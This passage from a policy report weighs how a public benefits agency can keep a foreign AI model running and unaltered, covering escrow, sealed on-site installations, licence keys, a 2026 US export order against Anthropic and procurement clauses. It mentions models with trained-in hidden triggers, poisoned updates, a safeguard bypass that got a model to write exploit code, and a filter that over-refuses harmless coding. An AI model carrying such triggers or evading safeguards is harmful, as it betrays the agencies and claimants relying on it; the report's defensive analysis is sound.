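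CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. China may also become less willing to share its models. In October 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls that CNAS, an American think tank, saw as a possible shift away from open weights.

A government can stop its companies from publishing the next model, but it cannot easily delete a copy already on the agency's disks. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights locally and keep enough machines to run them, instead of relying on a download site or a hosted service. Open weights can still contain hidden behaviour, so the agency would need to have this model audited too.

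For the benefits agency, a stored and tested open-weight model is the better fallback. It needs the same kind of machines as an escrowed model but no release procedure. Escrow is more worthwhile when a substitute would be hard to find, for example if the state has paid the vendor to train a closed model on years of its own case files. That deposit would have to include the base model, because the additional training is useless without it.

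### A reference copy for auditors

Escrow can also help while the service is still running, because the deposited copy gives the agency a better basis for comparison than its own earlier recordings. An auditor could send new files to both the copy and the live service and test whether the answers differ. The auditor could also use the copy to recompute a random sample of the vendor's answers, or to rerun an old claim for an appeal after the vendor has retired that version.

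Ordinary escrow agreements keep the deposit locked until a release, so the agency would have to negotiate this use separately. The agreement could let the auditor run the copy on isolated machines at the agent's or the vendor's site and take away only its answers. At the rental price assumed above, one day of testing every quarter would cost about $18,400 a year. That is more than the agency's whole bill for the hosted model, but a small amount for a group of public bodies that use the same version.

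The comparison works only if the deposited model is the promised one, because a vendor that serves a compressed copy could deposit the same copy. So the auditor should first check the deposit's hashes against the manifest.

Regular comparisons would also show whether the deposit runs. If the software failed to load or a file were missing, the auditor would find out while the vendor was still in business and its engineers could fix the problem.

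## Running a closed model inside the buyer's country

With escrow, the agency gets a working copy only after the service has ended. It could instead have a closed model running in its own country from the start. Vendors and cloud companies sell this in several forms, which differ mainly in what the vendor can still do to the model after installation.

### Who runs the machines

The simplest form is a data centre on the buyer's soil that the vendor or its cloud partner operates. Claims stay in the country, but the vendor can still replace the model or tighten a filter. Some of these services add controls over data. Customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw access at any time, according to the July 2026 survey by Meinhardt and colleagues. This protects the agency's stored files but doesn't prevent the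 vendor from changing the model.

In a locally operated cloud, a domestic company runs the machines using foreign technology. In France, S3NS, controlled by the defence and electronics group Thales, uses Google's cloud software. Bleu, a joint venture of French telecoms and IT companies, uses Microsoft's. A local operator might be able to hold back an update, but it still needs the foreign company to write the next one. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is a partial version of this arrangement, since EU residents run it separately from Amazon's other systems but Amazon owns it.

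An air-gapped installation has no link to the vendor's network. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes an air-gapped version of the product and a connected version, in which Google manages the hardware in the customer's building. Google offers its Gemini models on both, in sizes from a single server to hundreds of racks. The hosting company Cirrascale also sells Gemini in either form. An agency that buys "Gemini on your own premises" therefore has to check which version it is getting.

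Microsoft's disconnected product is called Sovereign Private Cloud. The agency should ask which models it includes, because it is of little use here if the closed model the agency tested is available only online.

| Arrangement | Example | Can the vendor change the model? | If the vendor stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-run data centre in the country | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Yes | Service can stop at once |
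| Locally operated cloud | S3NS, Bleu | Only through the local operator, if the contract and software give it that control | Operator may continue for a time without new software |
| Connected hardware on the customer's site | Google Distributed Cloud connected | Probably, since Google manages the hardware | Depends on what the system needs from Google |
| Disconnected installation | Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Only if the customer installs an update | Continues until a licence expires or the hardware fails |

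Governments buy disconnected clouds. Meinhardt and colleagues name systems that the company DNeX operates in Malaysia and Amazon's infrastructure for British intelligence agencies, but many other installations are classified. These examples show that governments trust disconnected clouds with sensitive data, but not which AI models run on them. The survey also notes doubts about how isolated some "air-gapped" systems are.

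### Installing a model the buyer cannot copy

A sealed local deployment is a closed model that runs on hardware inside the buyer's country, with the weights encrypted so that the buyer can use but not copy them. In the disconnected case, installation could work as follows:

1. The vendor encrypts the weights, packs them with the serving software, signs the package and delivers it on a disk.
2. The agency checks the signature, scans the package and compares its hashes with those in the auditor's manifest.
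3. The machine proves through attestation that it is running the approved loading software.
4. A key device on the site then releases the decryption key to that software, which unlocks the weights inside protected memory.
5. The agency's staff can send files and receive answers, but their administrator accounts cannot read the protected memory.

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* advertises this kind of protection for the connected version. It lists confidential virtual machines, which keep their memory encrypted while they run, and remote attestation through SGX, an Intel security technology. The overview does not specify who holds the decryption keys or whether the system has to renew a licence. The agency's contract should cover both points, because they determine whether the model would keep running after a cutoff.

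| Location of the key | What happens if the vendor stops cooperating |
|---|---|
| Vendor's server abroad | The model fails when it next needs the key, which may be at the next restart |
| Device on site, with an expiring licence | The model runs until the licence expires |
| Device on site, with no expiry | The model runs for as long as the agency can maintain the machines |

An expiring licence lets the vendor shut the model off without a connection, by withholding the next licence file. This may be a reasonable way to enforce payment, but the agency can limit the risk. If each licence lasts 90 days and the vendor renews it every 30, the agency always has at least 60 days left. That would have covered the 19-day interruption that followed the US directive of June 2026, whereas a seven-day licence would have expired within the first week.

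The agency should test this before it relies on the system. Staff should turn everything off, restart it without a network connection and move the clocks past the expiry date of every licence and security certificate. Unplugging the network cable is not enough, because a running model may already have its key in memory. If the system has a tamper-resistant clock, the vendor will have to help change it.

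Escrow also becomes easier because the encrypted weights and the machines are already in place. The escrow agent needs to hold only a permanent licence or key, which it releases if the vendor stops renewing. If the key works only inside approved hardware, anyone who stole it from the agent would still not have a usable copy of the model.

The vendor takes a risk, however, because the customer holds the chips and could tamper with them, whereas customers usually worry about tampering by the vendor. The attacks on Intel and AMD processors that researchers published in 2025 required physical access, which a government hosting the machines has for years. A vendor could ask for cameras, sealed cabinets and inspections, or offer only a smaller model. It might refuse to install its most capable model.

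### Updates the agency can refuse

With an ordinary pinned version, the buyer has to trust the vendor not to change the model. On a disconnected installation, the model stays the same unless someone carries new files into the building. The installation also includes the filters, hidden instructions and serving software, so the vendor cannot change those from abroad either. The vendor cannot redirect requests to a cheaper model, because it never receives them. Answers may still vary slightly because of sampling and rounding.

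The agency can test each new package beside the old one for a month and refuse it if too many files change queue. It needs a written right to do so, because the vendor may end support for the old version or make the next licence conditional on the update. If the installation is connected, the agency should also ask whether updates wait for its approval. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists "zero-touch updates" among the features of Google's platform. These save work for a customer who wants the latest software, but they could replace a version the agency has pinned.

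Refusing every update would be dangerous. The disconnected machines still have to open claimants' attachments, and a malicious attachment could take over the server through a newly found flaw in the document reader. The agency should therefore ask for security repairs to be packaged separately from new weights, so that it can install one without the other.

### Testing without seeing inside

With the model on its own machines, the agency can run far more tests, and the vendor cannot see them or treat them differently from ordinary requests. An earlier example needed three million requests for a good chance of hitting a one-in-a-million trigger, which would cost $150,000 at the hosted price. If the local system can process ten files a second, the same test takes about three and a half days, though the agency would still have to recognise the one strange answer.

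The seal prevents most deeper inspection. The agency cannot study the model's internal activity, train a copy to bring out hidden abilities or turn off safeguards that are part of the package. It also learns nothing about the training data from having the weights in the building. The vendor could let an independent auditor run approved inspection tools inside the protected memory and take out only the findings, but the contract would have to provide for that.

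Disconnecting a model stops later interference, but it does not disable a trigger trained into the weights before delivery. For example, someone could train a model to start missorting claims, without any signal from abroad, when a case file contains a date after January 2028.

### The Pentagon's installed copies of Claude

In 2026 a lawsuit produced evidence on whether a vendor can alter or disable a model already installed on a customer's closed network. The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude Gov models through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. When Anthropic refused to remove those limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

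The government first argued that Anthropic might interfere during a military operation. On 17 March Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would "alter or even shut off" the department's use of Claude.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reply, which came mainly from a declaration by its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. He said that once Anthropic had supplied the model to the department or its main contractor, it could not access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users asked it. Any change required a new model, which the cloud providers and the department tested before use. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

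Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his account alone would deserve some caution, but the department had strong reason to contradict him and offered no evidence that he was wrong. Michael's next declaration, a week later, dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk from updates. In later filings the government wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It was now concerned about "model poisoning", the risk that Anthropic might supply a new version with harmful behaviour built in.

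On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found it undisputed that the company had no back door into deployed models, and held that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. She also wrote that many defence suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. She considered this a general problem with such technology, and found that the government had shown no reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic.

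A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in April, when it refused to suspend a second designation that Hegseth had made under another law. In its ruling, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, the court noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. At a hearing in May, one of the judges, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

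On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national-security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

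The legal question is therefore unsettled, but the technical evidence is fairly clear. Anthropic could not reach the installed copies, and a bad update could have affected the department only if it passed the department's tests and the department installed it. A customer that distrusts its supplier but depends on it for regular updates still has a problem, even if the copy it runs today is safe.

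OpenAI says that under its agreement with the same department, it provides its models only through the cloud, controls access and monitoring, and can update the classifiers that check how people use them (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). If that description is accurate, OpenAI has more technical power to interrupt the department's work than Anthropic had with its installed models.

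### A foreign buyer's position

The evidence from the Pentagon case should apply to a foreign installation only if that installation works in the same way. Anthropic's statement that it could not shut down Claude would not be true of a system that needed a new licence from Anthropic every month. The case also would not reassure an agency whose hardware Google manages remotely.

The department also has the staff to test each new model and considerable power over an American supplier. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months while the department found a replacement, and had earlier threatened to force the company to drop its restrictions under the Defense Production Act. A foreign benefits agency could not give such an order, but the vendor's home government could, and it might use its power against the agency.

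This also makes the fear of a poisoned update harder to dismiss. Lin saw no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its own government's systems after a contract dispute. A foreign buyer has to consider whether a vendor would obey a secret order from its own government, which the case did not address. The agency could keep using a version it had already tested while an auditor examined the new one, but not forever.

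### Chips, repairs and new versions

Meinhardt and colleagues found that most products sold as sovereign are built on foreign technology. They differ from other foreign products mainly in where they run and who operates them. By June 2026, Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", its ready-made computing centres, in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly accounts for about $30 billion, or 14%, of Nvidia's revenue. Many smaller sellers that present themselves as local alternatives also use Nvidia's chips or adapt American models.

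OpenAI had 18 national partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries programme, about half of them tied to its Stargate data-centre project. Partners can get local processing and versions of ChatGPT adapted to their language, but they cannot inspect or modify the underlying models. OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, so a state cannot yet rely on even an announced local data centre.

The survey covers only the main sovereignty offerings of the five large American companies and a sample of smaller firms, and it relies on public information, much of it from the companies. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, and one of the survey's authors advises Google. But the survey's main conclusion is unflattering to those companies, so the funding is less likely to have shaped it.

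The benefits agency's first obstacle is cost. If a smaller closed model fits on one server with eight AI chips, equipment and electricity would cost about $74,000 to $119,000 a year at the prices used for the escrow example. That is six to ten times the agency's hosted bill, before the licence and any staff. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) adds that confidential computing, which would protect the weights here, carries a premium that some countries may not be able to afford. Sharing the server with other public bodies would help spread the cost.

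The agency would also need a second server, preferably in another building. CNAS warns that keeping everything in one country can make a service more fragile. In 2021 a fire at a French company's data centre in Strasbourg destroyed the data of thousands of customers. Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates later disabled two of Amazon's three data centres there, and the Emirates' rules on keeping data in the country had limited the use of back-ups abroad.

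Replacement chips may also be hard to get. American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The agency's engineers could adapt an open-weight model's software to another manufacturer's chips, although that might take a lot of work. They cannot do this with a sealed model, because only the vendor can approve new hardware and issue a key for it. If the last compatible server failed after a cutoff, the agency would still have the encrypted weights but could not run them.

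## When the vendor's government orders a change or a cutoff

A vendor has to obey its home government even when that means breaking a promise to a customer. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide. The more widely used one returned after 19 days, with a stricter filter.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

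The US government learned of Amazon's report and took it seriously. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

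Anthropic thought the danger was minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to see the document that prompted the alarm as misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. That supports Anthropic's account, although the government did not publish its own evidence at the time.

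At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not.

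Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. That evening, Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models would keep running. Buying through a cloud reseller gave no protection, because Fable 5 also disappeared from the services of AWS, Google and Microsoft.

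On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Older Claude models |
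|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | On general sale | Small group of partners | Available |
| 12 to 26 June | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Available |
| 26 to 30 June | Withdrawn | Approved US organisations | Available |
| From 1 July | Back on Anthropic's own services, with cloud resellers to follow | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic sought wider access | Available |

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go openly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its future models and their safeguards, and computing power to test them.

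The benefits agency would probably have lost nothing in June. It could not have tested and launched a new model in three days, and if it had pinned an older Claude model, it would have kept processing files as usual. But it would have been protected only by luck, because Lutnick could have listed an older model too.

### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China.

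US export law covers more than shipments out of the country. Sending an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and handing it to someone else within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter covered all of these.

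The order rested on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for the intelligence concern, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for applying these grounds to every foreign person.

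BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A buyer state therefore cannot assume that friendly officials at the State Department or a US trade agency will see such an order before the vendor does.

### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's authority plausible but thinks it depends on what the government was controlling. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But a customer of a hosted model never receives the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.

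The government could instead argue that certain answers, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool, are controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking every foreign user, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a "release" if it does not reveal the technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the weights or the source code. The government's best reply may be that users can distil a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

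The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form a computer runs, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a deemed export. If the possibility of slow, difficult extraction does not make object code controlled technology, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers controlled.

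BIS's past opinions also weaken its case. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Within a week of the order, Political Wire carried Politico's report on the dispute under the title *Trump’s Anthropic Restrictions May Be Illegal* (2026).

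The legal objections to controlling remote use seem strong to me, but they gave customers no practical protection. A company that has 90 minutes to comply and faces criminal penalties will switch the model off before contesting the order.

### One lawsuit and a new chip rule

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether remote use is an export. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion's law firm warns that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The firm was arguing its client's case, but the dispute did end without any limit on future orders.

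A lawsuit of this kind is a poor remedy for a short cutoff. If the government lifts the order before the court rules, the customer regains service but gets no precedent, and it may never recover its losses.

On 19 November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under US arms embargoes. Although the rule takes account of who will use the chips remotely, it controls the chips themselves, so it does not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

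The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, with preferential treatment for 18 close allies. Its removal leaves no published American control written specifically for model weights, but Commerce can still send another letter.

### A kill switch aimed at Europe?

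European politicians from many parties saw the order as proof that Washington could switch off their technology. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, says the order was not aimed at Europeans. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, Americans included. When the company refused, the officials needed a legal tool that worked immediately, and export control was the strongest one available.

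Export law depends on whether the recipient is foreign, which would explain why the order's wording excluded a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal. Christakis considers other American laws and finds none that clearly lets the government recall a model from domestic users overnight. For example, the Defense Production Act mainly gives the government power to direct production, and emergency economic powers generally require a threat from abroad.

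Christakis's account of the government's motives is convincing if the press reports he relies on are accurate. But it does not make the service any safer for a buyer state, because a benefits agency loses its model whether or not US officials had its country in mind. Christakis agrees that the dependency is real.

### What happens to a pinned version

A pin cannot keep a withdrawn model running, and the model may behave differently when it returns. If the agency had pinned Fable 5 on 9 June, it could have requested the same name on 1 July, and Anthropic's account contains no sign that the weights had changed. But the new classifier would have screened the agency's requests. This might have made little difference to benefit claims, since the classifier mainly affected coding and security work, but a government software team could have seen many more refusals.

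The configuration clause proposed for the agency would have required Anthropic to notify the agency of the new filter and let it retest. It would not have kept the old filter in place, because Anthropic could not responsibly restore a safeguard that had just led the government to act.

If a contract excuses changes "required by law", the agency could argue that the new classifier does not qualify. In his original letter, Lutnick demanded licences, not a classifier, and Anthropic trained the classifier while it was working with officials to get the controls lifted. The vendor would reply that it had no realistic alternative. The order form should therefore specify whether the exception covers changes that a vendor makes to satisfy a government, and let the agency end the contract without penalty if such changes spoil its results.

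### What happens to an audit

An audit, statistical test or attestation could show the agency that something had changed after 1 July, but the agency could only accept the changed service or stop using it.

A similar order could also block the audit. Under Lutnick's letter, a German auditor inspecting the weights in a clean room in California would probably have needed a licence, because direct access to weights is likely to count as a release of technology, according to *Harvard Law Review*. Anthropic's own foreign engineers lost access for two weeks. The letter's wording would also have covered staff at Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

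The agency might therefore need the home government's permission to examine a change that the same government had demanded. The agency can best prepare by having foreign auditors record reference answers, hashes and test results before any order arrives. These records would remain useful even if the auditors could not return.

### Whether releasing an escrow deposit is an export

I infer from the June letter that an export order could block the release of model weights from escrow, though no public source describes an order that has done so. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the movements the letter covered, including sending the model from one foreign country to another and retransferring it within a single foreign country.

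Suppose Anthropic had deposited a model with an escrow agent in the agency's capital a year before the order. If the letter had named that model, giving the agency the weights would apparently have counted as an in-country transfer, even though they had already left the United States. An early deposit avoids the need to export the weights during the crisis, but the agent still has to transfer the copy to the agency.

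| Where the copy is when the order arrives | What the agency still needs | Likely effect of wording like June's |
|---|---|---|
| Vault in the United States | Shipment abroad | Licence needed |
| Vault in a third country | Shipment to the agency's country | Licence needed |
| Vault in the agency's country | Handover within the country | Licence probably needed |
| Encrypted on the agency's machines, key held elsewhere | The key | Licence probably needed, since the key makes the weights usable |
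| Already running on the agency's machines, with a permanent key | Nothing | Probably no licence for continued use, but updates and repairs may stop |

The agency would have one argument for releasing a deposit already held in its own country. An "is informed" letter notifies a particular company, and Lutnick addressed his to Anthropic's chief executive, so an independent escrow agent could say it had received no notice. Commerce could then send the agent a letter too, and an agent with American clients or bank accounts would probably obey. A domestic agent with no American business would be freer to release the deposit, and a local court might order it to.

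A vendor is unlikely to sign an agreement openly designed to defy its own government. Its lawyers would probably insist on a clause making any release subject to export law. The agency should at least resist a clause requiring the vendor's consent at the time of release, because the vendor could not safely consent while an order was in force.

The agency or the vendor could apply for an export licence, but a government worried about foreign access to a dangerous model would have little reason to approve a complete copy. It might be more willing to approve an older model that only sorted claims.

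A sealed local deployment is therefore safer than a deposit that the agency still has to collect, but it depends on hardware. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though the rule excludes companies based in the United States that meet reporting requirements. An agency in Brasília with a permanent key could keep using its model, but might need American permission to replace a failed server.

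### Secret orders and demands for data

Anthropic announced the June order within hours, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Customers cannot rely on similar disclosure in future, because BIS does not normally publish these letters. An order to alter a filter for certain users would also be much easier to hide than a worldwide shutdown.

Outside tests and attestation work even when an order forbids the vendor to speak. If the hashes change without an announcement, the agency knows to retest, even if nobody can tell it why they changed.

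These checks do not detect a government's secret demand for data, because the model's answers stay the same when the vendor hands over copies of the agency's claims. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Under that rule, if the agency sent a thousand claims each working day, the vendor would hold about 21,000 of them at a time.

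The US CLOUD Act already allows such demands, and courts can forbid the provider to tell the customer. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work and keep secret what they know about it. In both cases, the agency's best protection is to limit what the vendor receives, either by removing names and addresses before sending a file or by running the model on its own machines.

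### Chinese vendors

China can also interrupt its companies' services, but its latest export proposal focuses on copies of models more than on remote use. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed new controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The joint announcement, 商务部、科技部's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. It also temporarily required companies to register before exporting the listed technologies, and this applied to exports already under way.

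China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), said that foreigners could still use restricted models through an API, an app or a website, because this would not count as exporting the technology. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would be an export. A Chinese company that installed one in its own overseas cloud could receive automatic approval, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control there.

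*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the draft restrictions would cover the core technology of any large model that has at least two trillion weights, used at least 10²⁶ calculations, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the weight threshold. Kimi K3 does too, but its published weights remain outside the controls because the proposal excludes technology that is already public.

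| | US letter of June 2026 | Chinese proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Two named Anthropic models | Categories of technology defined by thresholds |
| Hosted use from abroad | Licence needed | Not a technology export |
| Closed weights installed abroad | Licence needed | Permission needed for restricted models |
| Weights already published | Not at issue, since both models were closed | Excluded |
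| Position by December | Lifted on 30 June | Comment period over; registration required until the revised list takes effect |

If the benefits agency used hosted ERNIE 5.0, the proposal would not affect its daily service. A deposit in a foreign vault or a sealed local deployment would probably need permission once the list took effect. If Baidu had promised a deposit in September but not delivered it by 16 October, it would probably fall under the registration duty, which covers unfinished exports.

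Despite the exemption for hosted use, the Chinese government could still cut off service by changing the list or using other powers. It has already blocked the sale of a company that had moved abroad. Manus, which makes an AI agent, was developed in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta then announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026 Chinese authorities prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. A buyer state should therefore be cautious about assuming that a vendor's foreign subsidiary, or technology already abroad, is beyond the home government's reach.

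### Was June 2026 an exception?

There are good reasons to think orders like the June one will be rare. The models were unusually good at finding software flaws, Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. It lifted the controls after 18 days. The order also hurt American exporters. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source warned that global customers would find it harder to commit to American AI.

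But the government has since influenced other releases without sending such a letter. HSF Kramer cites reports that it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski, in the sovereign AI paper discussed earlier, also cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which the government can review a new model for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary that process is when officials can impose export controls on a company that does not cooperate.

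These interventions all concerned the newest models, usually around their launch. The benefits agency can avoid much of the risk by choosing a model that has been on sale for several months, since it needs reliable sorting more than the latest abilities. A national cyber defence centre has a harder choice, because the newest models are the most useful for its work and also the ones a government is most likely to restrict.

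States have paid for alternatives to foreign technology even without a recent cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States.

A future order might also fall more heavily on foreign customers than the one in June. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for Americans too because it could not identify foreigners quickly enough. It has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If vendors can sort users by nationality, they could cut off a foreign benefits agency while American customers keep access. In June about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly urged the government to lift the controls,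 but fewer Americans would have a reason to object if only foreigners lost access.

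## How states obtain stronger terms and enforce them

The benefits agency spends $12,500 a year, so it can't expect a vendor to rewrite its contract. But its government can draft clauses for all government purchases, put requirements into law, offer the vendor something in return, or negotiate with the vendor's home government.

### The American procurement clause

In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a clause for the AI it buys through its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) allowed the government to run its own tests on the live system at any time, without having to show them to anyone, and required the contractor to supply tools to automate them. The clause also overrode conflicting commercial terms, so a vendor could not have used its ban on reverse engineering to stop the tests.

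Another provision barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require anyone to retrain the model. The provision would have helped the benefits agency if a filter was refusing its forty files a day, but not if the refusals came from the model's training.

Companies objected strongly to GSA's draft AI clause. GSA's June revision dropped the ban on refusals and softened a rule that allowed only American AI, but it kept unannounced testing and required 30 days' notice before a contractor replaced or materially changed a model (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The revision also protected trade secrets and gave contractors a chance to fix a breach before termination for cause (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks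 Feedback*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

GSA issued the final text of the clause in the autumn as a "class deviation", which lets its officials use the clause before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* confirms that the clause still takes precedence over a vendor's own terms.

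In March 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated the EU's model contract clauses for buying AI. The clauses are voluntary, and a public body can attach the full version to a contract for a high-risk system or a lighter version to a contract for other systems. They follow the AI Act closely, with duties on risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy.

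| | GSA draft, March 2026 | GSA clause, in force since October 2026 | EU model clauses, high-risk version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Existing documents on request | Summaries of recorded actions, including which model handled a request | Supplier must cooperate with audits by or for the buyer |
| Notice of harmful changes | Within 7 days of the contractor identifying one | Same | No comparable fixed period |
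| Testing | Government's own tests on the live system | Same, with "best efforts" to supply the tools | Supplier must meet agreed levels of accuracy and robustness |
| Trying a replacement | "Reasonable effort" to give 30 days, or 15 for minor versions | Same, but weaker if another company retires the model | No comparable fixed period |
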